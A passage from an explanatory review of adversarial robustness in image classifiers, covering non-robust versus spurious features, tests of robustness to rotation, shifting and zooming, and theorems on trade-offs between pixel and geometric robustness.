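The second gap is depth, because a deep network has no single set of weights on its inputs. Near any given picture, though, it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient of its output with respect to the input. A small attack can move the output by about ε times the dual norm of that gradient, so one would expect adversarial training to keep that norm small.

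*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for two-layer networks. As the number of examples and neurons grows and the budget shrinks to zero, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible on clean data. Among classifiers with that accuracy, it minimizes the average dual norm of its gradient plus a measure of its complexity. The theorem covers a close relative of adversarial training, and the two coincide only for certain loss functions.

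The dual norm that causes the attacker's dilemma therefore also appears beyond linear models. But this result does not establish the trade-off between accuracy and resistance. The theorem concerns budgets near zero, where adversarial training only selects among classifiers that are already the most accurate, whereas the predictor in the worked example gives up accuracy for resistance. As ε shrinks in that example, the best weights return to (1, 0). The usual budgets are large enough to lower clean accuracy, so they lie outside the limit that Lunk and colleagues analysed.

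Their account fits a known weakness of ℓ∞ training. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the sum of absolute values, and penalising that sum favours gradients that are zero for most pixels. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, start from the finding that ℓ∞ models depend on a few important pixels and fail when noise or a patch covers them. Their method cut the error under such noise by up to 60% while preserving pixel robustness. The penalty does not determine where the important pixels lie, so ℓ∞ training should reduce the use of the background if they are on the object and increase it if they are around the object.

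Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of the theorem. It assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for an object and its background but not for the colour of the object itself. It also describes the objective averaged over all possible data, so it does not cover what training finds from a limited number of pictures. The theorem shows that adversarial training can reward spurious features, but only experiments can show how much it does so in a real network.

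### The opposing view

Other researchers had expected adversarial training to make backgrounds matter less. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, identify spurious correlation as the cause of adversarial weakness, and *CausalAdv* (2021) ties that weakness to correlations between labels and the style of a picture. If they are right, a network that resists attack should have stopped using spurious correlations, including those between labels and backgrounds.

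Both are close to an influential argument by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

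$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Standard training still uses it, because any feature that agrees with the label lowers the loss. An attacker can then reverse that agreement.

Their main experiment checked that such features exist in ordinary data:

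1. Train a standard classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a class at random and change the pixels slightly until the classifier gives that class as its answer.
3. Relabel the picture with the chosen class. To a person it now looks mislabelled, for example a dog marked "ship".
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures only, and test it on the original test pictures with their correct labels.

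The new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. In a harder version, step 2 always moved a given class to the same wrong class, so the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that predict the class.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also found that some attacks work differently. An attack that also changes the answers of other copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, probably alters a feature of the data, while one that fools only the network under attack probably exploits a quirk of that network. On a standard ResNet-50, 64.3% of the successful attacks with a budget of 1/255 had almost no effect on the other copies, but at the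 usual 8/255 only 0.2% did. Most attacks of the size normally used in adversarial training therefore rely on non-robust features.

A rival explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition at least partly causes adversarial examples. The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training on artificial data removed exactly the non-robust features, which left the network with fewer features to represent.

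### How both can hold

The two views conflict only if "non-robust" and "spurious" mean the same thing. A feature is non-robust if a small pixel change can reverse it, and spurious if it does not belong to the object. A feature can be either, both or neither. For the race car, examples might be:

| | Small pixel changes cannot reverse it | Small pixel changes can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The car's outline | Faint detail in the paintwork |
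| Spurious | A broad stretch of grass or asphalt | Faint texture in the grass |

Adversarial training discourages everything in the right-hand column. The classifier then has to rely more on the left-hand column, which includes the background.

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training makes a classifier drop many weak features and keep one strong one. Their analysis does not depend on what the features stand for, so the strong one could be the background and the weak ones fine details of the object. In that case, if the test pictures had random backgrounds, the robust classifier's accuracy would drop from 95% to 50%, while a classifier that uses only the weak features would stay at 99.9%. If the strong feature were the object's outline, the same training would be an improvement.

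The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. It has two classes with means +μ and −μ, and the best standard classifier weights each independent feature by its mean divided by its variance v. ℓ2 adversarial training keeps the mean but replaces the variance with a larger one:

$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. Suppose a fine detail of the object has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.001, and the background has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The standard weights are 100 and 1, so the background contributes 9% of the average score. At λ = 10 the weights become 0.90 and 0.84, and the background contributes 90%. The detail is much the more reliable of the two, but it is too small to survive the attack.

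Moayeri and colleagues tested the reverse effect, in which a spurious feature makes a network harder to attack. They assigned red to five of the CIFAR-10 classes and green to the other five, then tinted each picture by adding 0.25 to every value in one of those two colour channels. The tint matched the class in anything from half the pictures to 19 out of 20, and the remaining pictures got the other colour. They trained ResNet-18 networks on these pictures in the standard way and attacked them on test pictures with the same colour pattern. The stronger the correlation between colour and class, the higher the accuracy, both on clean pictures and under attack, and the gain under attack was up to four times as large as the gain on clean pictures. Making pictures brighter or darker had a similar effect, as did matching backgrounds to classes on ImageNet-9.

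A shift of 0.25 is about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, so an attacker within that budget cannot remove it. The colour cannot identify the class by itself, but it rules out about half the alternatives. The gain depends on the test pictures having the same colour pattern as the training pictures. If the pattern were reversed, the colour would mislead the network, as the flipped correlation does in the worked example. The colour networks had standard training, so this part of the experiment shows that a spurious feature can help against attacks, but not that adversarial training leads networks to use one.

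Some spurious features are non-robust, which gives the opposing view some support. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), networks trained only on adversarial changes to bird pictures relied heavily on the land or water behind the bird. Tiny pixel changes can therefore carry information about backgrounds, and adversarial training should remove a network's reliance on that information.

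Non-robust features do not always help, either. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The standard network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust one alone on 4.3%. Filtering out the high frequencies corrected the standard network on up to 31.8% of the pictures that only the robust one had got right, so fine patterns had probably misled it there. The others are weak evidence about non-robust features, because any two networks disagree on some pictures.

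Whether losing non-robust features helps a classifier depends on how the test images differ from the training images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* that adversarial training lowered accuracy on one set of tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%. On copies with noise, blur, altered contrast and similar damage, it raised average accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8%. Such damage often destroys the fine patterns that robust models don't use. Swapping the background leaves the fine patterns on the object intact but changes a large feature that robust models still use.

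## Rotation, shifting and zooming: what tests found

A rotation, shift or zoom moves the scene on the pixel grid and pushes part of it out of the frame but, unlike a new background, doesn't change the scene itself. A classifier has geometric robustness if it still classifies images correctly after such changes, up to a stated limit. Many papers call this spatial robustness. Most of the evidence on robust models is about rotations and shifts, and the results depend heavily on how researchers pick the angles and distances to test.

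### Random and worst-case transformations

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction, followed by shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for 299 by 299 ImageNet pictures). Each transformation has only three adjustable numbers: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a 30° rotation moves content at the middle of a border by about 8 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width, but people usually still recognise the object.

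A random test applies one randomly chosen transformation to each picture, which estimates a network's accuracy on carelessly framed photographs. A worst-case test counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every permitted transformation. Since there are infinitely many angles, the researchers tested a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles two degrees apart, or 775 combinations. The network may still fail between grid points, so accuracy on the grid is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy.

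Random transformations and the grid can give very different results for the same network. If 5% of transformations make a network misclassify a picture, the chance of finding the error is 5% with one random transformation, about 40% with ten, and almost 100% with the grid. A standard CIFAR-10 network had 60.9% accuracy under random transformations and 2.8% on the grid. For most pictures, only a few transformations fooled the network, but for a sizeable minority, 20% or more did.

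### Why gradient search misses the worst cases

The rotation and shift depend smoothly on three numbers, so an attacker can also follow the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers, as PGD does with pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues ran this search for 200 steps per picture and compared it with the worst of ten random transformations and with the grid. The table gives the percentage accuracy after each search.

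| Search | MNIST, standard | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8 | 81.2 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.3 | 51.2 | 20.1 | 19.4 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 31.4 |

Ten random guesses beat 200 gradient steps in every column. When the researchers plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low, so a search that climbs the nearest one usually stops before it finds an error. On MNIST, the loss also has large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. In contrast, when Mądry and colleagues repeatedly searched for pixel attacks, all their searches reached nearly the same loss. One likely reason is that a search over thousands of pixel values has more ways to keep climbing than a search over three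 numbers.

The small number of parameters also makes the grid possible. Trying just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture would mean testing 2^3,072 combinations.

A weak search can also rank two networks' robustness in the wrong order. In the gradient search, the robust CIFAR-10 network appears far more fragile than the standard one, and the robust MNIST network slightly less fragile. Grid search reverses both results, so comparing geometric robustness with gradient attacks alone is unreliable. Adversarial training may smooth the CIFAR-10 network's loss, so that its gradients lead the search to errors more often.

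### Borders and blended pixels

Rotating a square picture by 30° pushes about 15% of it out of the frame and leaves the same area empty at the corners. Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty area with black, so lost content and black corners could have caused errors as well as the rotation itself. To separate these effects, they trained new networks on pictures placed on a larger black canvas, where nothing could leave the frame. The standard CIFAR-10 network still had only 6.6% accuracy on the grid, and the ImageNet network had 15.4%, less than half its score without the canvas. Lost content is therefore not the main cause of the errors.

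Accuracy also depends on how the gaps are filled. Networks trained with black filling lost significant accuracy when the researchers filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture instead, and vice versa. The canvas tests covered only standard networks and networks trained on rotated pictures, so we cannot tell from them whether black corners affect robust models more. They might if the frequency account is right, because a black corner is a large, mostly low-frequency change.

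Blending neighbouring pixel values probably has the opposite effect. A shift of half a pixel turns black and white stripes one pixel wide into uniform grey. The five shifts in the CIFAR-10 grid are 1.5 pixels apart, so many of its 775 pictures are slightly blurred even without rotation. Robust models tolerate blur much better than standard ones, so this kind of test may make them look better than they would on photographs taken with a tilted camera.

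### Standard and robust models side by side

The study's robust networks had the same architectures as the standard ones but were trained on ℓ∞ attacks, using the method of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "worst" means the worst case on the grid.

| Test | MNIST, standard | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
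| Clean | 99.3 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Random shift | 98.6 | 93.7 | 88.5 | 78.2 | 73.2 |
| Random rotation | 95.7 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 67.9 |
| Random, both | 94.2 | 88.0 | 60.9 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Worst shift | 89.8 | 34.1 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Worst rotation | 71.0 | 72.0 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 45.0 |
| Worst, both | 26.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 31.4 |

On MNIST, adversarial training made the network much less tolerant of shifts. Under the worst shift, the standard network lost 10% of its correct answers and the adversarially trained one lost 65%. Lower accuracy on clean images cannot explain this gap, because the two networks differ there by less than a percentage point. Under rotation alone, they did about equally well.

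On CIFAR-10 the robust network scored lower than the standard one in most tests, but its accuracy on unmodified images was also 12 points lower. As a share of starting accuracy, the robust network lost less than the standard one under random shifts and rotations together (27% against 34%) and under the worst shift (26% against 29%). It lost slightly more under random rotation (22% against 19%) and about the same under the worst rotation (74% against 73%). The robust network was not consistently more fragile in these tests.

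Random cropping may explain why the results on the two datasets differ. Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes random crops, which show the network each object in many positions, but the MNIST networks were trained without them. Without crops, a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the worst shift fell from 66.2% to 46.1%, and an ImageNet network's from 60.4% to 45.2%. Crops may therefore hide a harmful effect of adversarial training that is visible on MNIST. Training a robust CIFAR-10 network without crops would test this.

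The final version of the paper, published in 2019, describes the two kinds of robustness as "largely orthogonal", meaning that improving one has little effect on the other. This fairly summarizes the CIFAR-10 results, but on MNIST the more pixel-robust network is far less robust to shifts, which is evidence that pixel robustness can lower geometric robustness. The researchers trained no ℓ∞ network on ImageNet, so the paper has no evidence on robust models for large photographs. When they applied pixel attacks on top of rotations and shifts, the combined loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

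### Larger budgets and wider rotations

Engstrom and colleagues compared a standard network with one robust network per dataset, so their results cannot show a trend. In *You can't have it all* (2020), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained networks at several ℓ∞ budgets, which were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for the colour pictures. Their networks included a LeNet on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of pictures in 100 classes) and a DenseNet-121 on Tiny ImageNet. They applied random rather than worst-case transformations, with rotations of up to 180° in either direction.

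The main measure was the rate of invariance, the share of test pictures whose predicted label stays the same after the transformation. On all four datasets, this rate fell as the training budget grew, for rotations, shifts and both together. TRADES, another common adversarial training method, gave the same pattern.

The rate of invariance starts at 100% for every network, which makes the curves easy to compare, but it also counts wrong answers. A network that calls a cat a dog gains credit if it still calls the rotated cat a dog, and loses credit if it changes its answer to "cat". The pictures a network gets wrong are often borderline cases whose labels change easily, so a less accurate network could have a lower rate of invariance without being more fragile on the pictures it gets right. The researchers also plotted accuracy for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and found the same trend, but robust networks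 start from a lower clean accuracy, so those curves do not show whether robust networks are more fragile on the pictures they get right.

A later version of the paper gives accuracies for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Training | Clean | Random rotation, up to 180° | PGD attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Standard, with rotations up to 180° | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.00% |
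| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |

The standard and adversarially trained VGG-16 networks had almost the same accuracy on rotated pictures. The standard one lost 63% of its correct answers and the adversarially trained one 59%, so by this measure adversarial training did not make the network more fragile. But the 180° range included upside-down pictures, on which both networks may do too badly to show much difference, so the result could be different at smaller angles.

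Kamath and colleagues also did the reverse, making networks more robust to rotation and measuring how their pixel robustness changed. They chose equivariant networks, whose internal features move with the picture. Ordinary convolutional networks have this property for shifts, because they apply the same filters at every position. Group-equivariant networks extend it to quarter turns by also applying rotated copies of each filter. Networks still have to learn the angles in between from training, so the researchers trained both types on random rotations within a range they widened step by step from 0° to 180°.

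As the range of rotations used in training widened, the networks changed fewer of their answers when pictures were rotated but more under pixel attack. On MNIST, the ordinary convolutional network's accuracy under a fixed PGD attack fell from about 65% without rotated training pictures to 20% with the full range of rotations. The average smallest ℓ2 change needed to alter its answer fell from about 5 to less than 4, which suggests that learning rotations moved the boundaries between classes closer to the test pictures.

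This loss from training on rotated pictures is tiny at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, because a standard VGG-16 already has only 0.05% accuracy under attack. It is visible only at smaller budgets, such as 2/255. The wider range of rotations also made the task harder, and clean accuracy dropped by 8 points, so part of the effect may come from a network of fixed size having to learn more. Kamath and colleagues attribute the effect to a real conflict between the two kinds of robustness, and they proved that such a conflict exists for an artificial dataset.

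### Robust features under rotation

If networks fail on rotated pictures because they use fragile pixel patterns, removing those patterns should help. To do this, Ilyas and colleagues had made a training set in which only robust features predict the class. Guided by an adversarially trained network, they altered randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures until each one had the features that the network associates with the class of another picture. Networks trained on this set in the standard way have some robustness to pixel attacks, although they see none in training.

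*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (Wang and Horne, 2020) tested whether such networks also resist rotation. Wang and Horne trained one ResNet-50 on the original pictures and another on the robust-feature pictures, then searched for the worst transformation with the same 775-point grid and some weaker versions of it.

| Worst case over | Original pictures | Robust-feature pictures | Correct answers kept, original | Correct answers kept, robust-feature |
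|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 94.8% | 84.8% | – | – |
| Rotations up to 10° | 81.0% | 67.8% | 85% | 80% |
| Rotations up to 30° | 36.8% | 24.9% | 39% | 29% |
| Rotations up to 10° and shifts | 63.3% | 52.3% | 67% | 62% |
| Rotations up to 30° and shifts | 15.3% | 9.9% | 16% | 12% |

The network trained on robust features did worse in every test, even after allowing for its lower clean accuracy. The gap remained when the researchers used a spatial transformer, a network that includes a component to estimate and correct an object's pose, and added rotations of up to 30° to the training. On the full grid, the spatial transformer scored 67.5% when trained on the original pictures and 48.6% when trained on the robust-feature ones.

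Wang and Horne also tracked a ResNet-34 during training. The share of successful pixel attacks rose early on, as clean accuracy went from about 60% to 80%, while the share of successful rotations and shifts stayed roughly constant. They conclude that the theory of non-robust features does not extend to rotations and shifts. Their results are good evidence that removing non-robust features does not cure vulnerability to rotations and shifts, but weaker evidence that it makes the vulnerability worse, because the altered pictures are artificial and produce a less accurate classifier. Training a network on the original pictures and stopping at 85% accuracy would have been a useful control.

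On a grid with the same limits, Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network scored 2.8% and Wang and Horne's scored 15.3%. The second network was a different ResNet whose training included somewhat larger shifts, rotations of up to 2° and small colour changes. The gap between these two standard networks is larger than the gap between the standard and robust networks in the earlier study, so small differences in geometric robustness between models from separate studies mean little.

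### Steadier answers on video

A moving camera produces small shifts, turns and zooms together, without black corners or artificial resampling. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, used video clips to compare a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. The probability assigned to the correct label varied less from frame to frame for the adversarially trained network.

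This agrees with Taori and colleagues, who found that robust models did better on neighbouring video frames than expected from their clean accuracy. But robust networks also tend to give lower probabilities, which can vary less. If a probability averages 5% over a clip, its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.22, compared with 0.5 for an average of 50%. Sietzen and colleagues found the robust model less steady than the standard one on most turning objects, but views of a turning object also differ more than neighbouring video frames, which are nearly identical.

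Harrington and colleagues link the steadier predictions to the network's internal features, which followed a straighter path from frame to frame of a clip in adversarially trained classifiers than in standard ones. Networks designed to tolerate shifts did not show these straighter paths, so stability on video and robustness to shifts are probably separate properties.

### Zoom

There is much less evidence on how robust models respond to zoom than on how they respond to rotation. Users of Perturber noticed that a robust Inception-V1 reacted unexpectedly to zooming, but they were exploring only a few rendered objects. Several larger measurements cover only standard networks, which also have trouble with zoom.

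In *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), six widely used ImageNet networks, including a DenseNet and a VGG-19, became steadily less accurate as the researchers enlarged the pictures. They suggest that the training photographs show objects from too narrow a range of distances. Shrinking a picture causes errors too. *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameters* (2021) gives results for pictures shrunk in steps of 10% of the original size, with black filling the space around them. A ResNet-18 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, had this accuracy:

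| Size, as a share of the original | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 89.7% | 85.4% | 76.4% | 60.4% | 44.5% | 16.1% |

The first step caused a drop of only 2 points, but the step from 70% to 60% caused a drop of 16. A test that stops at a mild zoom could therefore miss most of the effect.

If robust models were tested in the same way, the results would be hard to interpret because zooming changes several things at once. Enlarging a picture by 20% around an object that fills half of it raises the object's share to 72% and removes much of the background. If a robust model uses the background more than a standard one does, that loss alone could lower its accuracy. Shrinking adds a black border, which is a new background. It also turns broad shapes into finer ones, since halving a picture's size doubles the frequency of its patterns.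 If robust models depend mainly on low frequencies, shrinking should harm them more than enlarging does. The studies above did not test this prediction.

A useful test would vary size and position separately. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) describes a suitable procedure, which resizes each picture to 36 scales and crops each resized copy at nine positions, making 324 versions. The paper applies it to six classifiers, from AlexNet to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, but none of them was adversarially trained.

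Studies in which zooming or shifting defeats an attack do not show that an adversarially trained network will recognise a clean picture after it is zoomed or rotated. An adversarial pixel change is tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels, and moving the picture can spoil it. In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019), attacked pictures lost the attacker's label faster than clean pictures lost theirs as both were shrunk, which helps to detect attacks. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses small shifts of the input to weaken pixel attacks. Rotations also helped, but less than shifts, partly because convolutional filters adapt to shifts and not to rotations.

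## Whether pixel robustness and geometric robustness must conflict

On MNIST, adversarial training made a network much worse at handling shifts, while on CIFAR-10 it made little difference. Such tests cannot show whether a better network could have both kinds of robustness. Two groups have proved limits that hold for every classifier, but only on artificial tasks. Both adapted the task that Tsipras and colleagues used to explain the loss of clean accuracy, in which a classifier can rely on one strong feature or many weak ones. The proofs apply to photographs only if photographs have the properties the proofs assume.

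### One strong feature in a grid of weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, arrange the features in a grid, like the pixels of a picture. Their task has five premises:

1. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1.
2. One strong feature, x₀, has a known place in the grid. Its value comes from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. If α is 2, its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.
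3. The other d features are weak. Each has mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d. They all follow the same distribution, so it makes no difference which weak feature is where.
4. A pixel attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, which again reverses the weak features but has little effect on x₀.
5. A geometric attacker can swap x₀ with the value at any of N places, counting its own. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7, or 49.

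A classifier that uses only x₀ resists the pixel attacker, but a shift puts a weak value where x₀ should be. A classifier that ignores the N places and adds up the remaining weak features resists shifts, but the pixel attacker can reverse all of those features. The theorem states that no classifier does much better on average:

$$\tfrac12\big(\text{error under pixel attack} + \text{error under shifts}\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

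The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so when x₀ has many possible places, no classifier can do much better than always giving the same answer, which has an average error of one half.

With 200 weak features, α = 2 and N = 49, η is 0.14 and the pixel attacker can change each value by 0.28. The two simple classifiers then have these errors:

| What the classifier uses | Error under pixel attack | Error under shifts | Average |
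|---|---|---|---|
| Only x₀, at its usual place | 8% | almost 100% | 54% |
| Only the 152 weak features that shifts cannot reach | 96% | 4% | 50% |

The shift attack on x₀ is strong because the attacker needs only one of 48 weak values to have the wrong sign, and one almost always does. A classifier can easily get either kind of robustness alone, with an error below 10%. But Tramèr and Boneh calculated that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two.

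### Why no classifier escapes

The argument is easiest to follow if the second attacker can instead change the values by 2 in total, which is enough to reverse the strong feature x₀. When the label is +1, the pixel attacker reverses the weak features, leaving a positive strong feature among weak features typical of −1. When the label is −1, the second attacker reverses the strong feature, which gives the same combination. The two kinds of attacked input follow the same distribution but have different correct labels. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so the two accuracies add up to at most 100%.

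A shift can only move x₀, so Tramèr and Boneh had to show that moving it achieves nearly the same result:

1. The attacker takes an input with label −1 and swaps x₀ with the value at a random one of the N places. The strong value is now hidden among weak ones, and the result looks almost exactly like an input with no strong feature at all.
2. An input with a positive strong feature would have given almost the same result after a random swap. The attacker can therefore run the process backwards and swap into the usual place a value that looks like a positive strong feature.
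3. The two swaps together still leave the original x₀ in one of the N places, so the attacker has stayed within the limits.

The 49 values do not hide the original x₀ completely, because x₀ still raises or lowers their total by about 1, while the total varies randomly by about 7. A classifier can use this small effect, so the limit for 49 places is 42.5% rather than 50%. With more places, the random variation grows as √N and the effect becomes harder to detect.

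### Do photographs meet the premises?

Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so their theorem does not necessarily mean the conflict is inevitable in practice. They suspect instead that current networks learn superficial statistics that resemble those in the artificial task.

The strong feature is hard to locate because its value is ordinary. When the label is +1, about nine of the 48 weak values nearby exceed 1 by chance. If x₀ were close to +10 or −10 instead, a classifier could return the sign of whichever of the 49 values had the largest magnitude, and neither attack would succeed. The outline of a race car is more like this large value, because it consists of many pixels in a characteristic arrangement, and a network can learn to find it in different places. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, which should help. The MNIST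 result is closer to the artificial task. MNIST digits are centred and the networks trained without random crops, so a robust network could learn to expect particular strokes at fixed places.

The free reshuffling in the third and fifth premises is even less realistic. The attacker in the proof swaps only two values, whereas a real shift moves all the pixels together, so neighbouring pixels stay together and textures keep their patterns. A real rotation also blends neighbouring values, which damages fine detail. Pixel attacks and rotation then both harm the weak features, and relying on broad shapes could protect against both. That protection is not automatic, since the network that Wang and Horne trained on robust features did worse on rotated pictures than an ordinary one.

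Real transformations can also leave detectable traces. Rotated CIFAR-10 pictures have black corners, and Tramèr and Boneh note that a classifier could check for these and pass such pictures to a network specialised in rotations. This would give the best possible average over the two attacks, the quantity that the theorem limits. It might not work as well against an attacker who chooses the more damaging change for each picture.

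The restriction to two classes matters least. The argument needs only a pair of classes that the two attacks can make indistinguishable, and ImageNet has many candidates among its similar dog breeds. But a conflict between two breeds would not make it harder to tell a race car from a jellyfish, so the average error over all classes could be far below one half.

Human vision is the strongest reason to doubt that the conflict is unavoidable. The proof requires attacked inputs from the two classes to be nearly indistinguishable, but people can usually label attacked photographs correctly. They barely notice a change of four brightness steps per value, and they recognise most objects after a 30° turn. If a person can correctly label both a race car with altered pixels and a rotated lorry, the two pictures are distinguishable and the proof's crucial step fails. The human visual system therefore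 has both kinds of robustness, within the limits that people tolerate. A network may still be unable to learn both kinds from a million labelled photographs. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on both kinds of change did worse on each than specialised networks, and Rowe and colleagues found the same in most of their settings.

### A theorem about rotation

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, the 2021 version of their rotation study, prove a limit for random rotations. They keep the strong feature still and rotate the weak ones around it:

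1. As in the original task, the strong feature x₀ equals the label y with probability p. It is at the centre of the picture, so rotation never moves it.
2. Each of the d weak features has variance 1 and mean 2cₜy/√d, where cₜ is +1 or −1. The signs cₜ form a fixed pattern, which comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Any rotated copy of the pattern differs from the original in a large share of places.
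3. A rotation moves the weak features around in a cycle. A quarter turn moves them by d/4 places.
4. A pixel attacker can change every value by up to 4/√d, which is enough to reverse all the weak features.

Because of the pattern, rotation can lower a classifier's accuracy in this task. For suitable values of p, the best classifier for upright inputs is at least 97% accurate on them, and the best classifier for inputs rotated by a known angle is equally accurate on those. But the classifier for upright inputs is at most 85% accurate on the rotated ones.

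The theorem then states that if a classifier's accuracy under pixel attack is at least 1 − η, its accuracy on randomly rotated inputs is at most

$$\frac{\eta\,p}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.95, this limit barely restricts accuracy on rotated inputs. Leaving the input unchanged is one of the permitted attacks, so clean accuracy must be at least as high as accuracy under attack. Together with the known trade-off between the two, this means that η cannot be smaller than 1 − p, which is 0.05 here. At η = 0.05 the formula gives a limit of 95%, and above about 0.053 it gives more than 100% and rules out nothing. The limit would fall to 19% at η = 0.01, but no classifier can reach the required 99% accuracy under attack in this task.

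A classifier that uses only x₀ therefore has 95% accuracy both under attack and on rotated inputs. In this task, pixel robustness guarantees robustness to rotation. According to the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, an attacker can imitate a rotation by changing each weak feature by 0 or ±4/√d, which stays within the budget. Any classifier is then at least as accurate on rotated inputs as it is under the strongest permitted pixel attack.

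The supplement also gives a modified limit that gets tighter for larger rotations. For half turns, this limit approaches the accuracy of random guessing as p approaches one half and η approaches zero. No classifier can approach that case either, because η must be at least about one half when p is close to one half.

A conflict remains only if a classifier must exceed 95% accuracy on rotated inputs, because it would then have to use the weak features, which the attacker can reverse. Under the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved, a classifier with 99% accuracy on rotated inputs could have at most 19% under attack. This is the known conflict between accuracy and pixel robustness, applied to rotated inputs, and Kamath and colleagues say that their proof follows from it. It cannot explain the gradual loss of invariance in their experiments, as they acknowledge in the supplement. Their preprint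 stated that a model cannot have both kinds of robustness, but the published version softens this to "not always possible".

A classifier that ignored rotation completely would be undesirable, because it would have to give the same label to a handwritten 6 and to a 9 that looks like that 6 turned upside down.

### When a model ignores too much

The same problem arises with pixel changes if the budget is too large. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) contrasts ordinary adversarial examples with invariance adversarial examples, in which a small change alters what people see but not the model's answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but models that are too insensitive still classify it as a 3.

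*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that first turns every pixel of an MNIST digit black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This makes the classifier very resistant to small changes, because most pixels are already close to 0 or 1. But it also erases any stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.4, which people can see, so a 4 with some faint strokes can become identical to a 1. Adversarial training can produce similar behaviour on its own. Tramèr and Boneh inspected the first layer of a robust MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.3 and found that its strong filters respond only to pixels brighter than 0.3 or 0.7.

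To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 MNIST test digits as follows:

1. For each digit, search the training set for pictures of other digits, and rotate and shift them slightly to match it.
2. Choose the one that is closest to the original in pixel terms.
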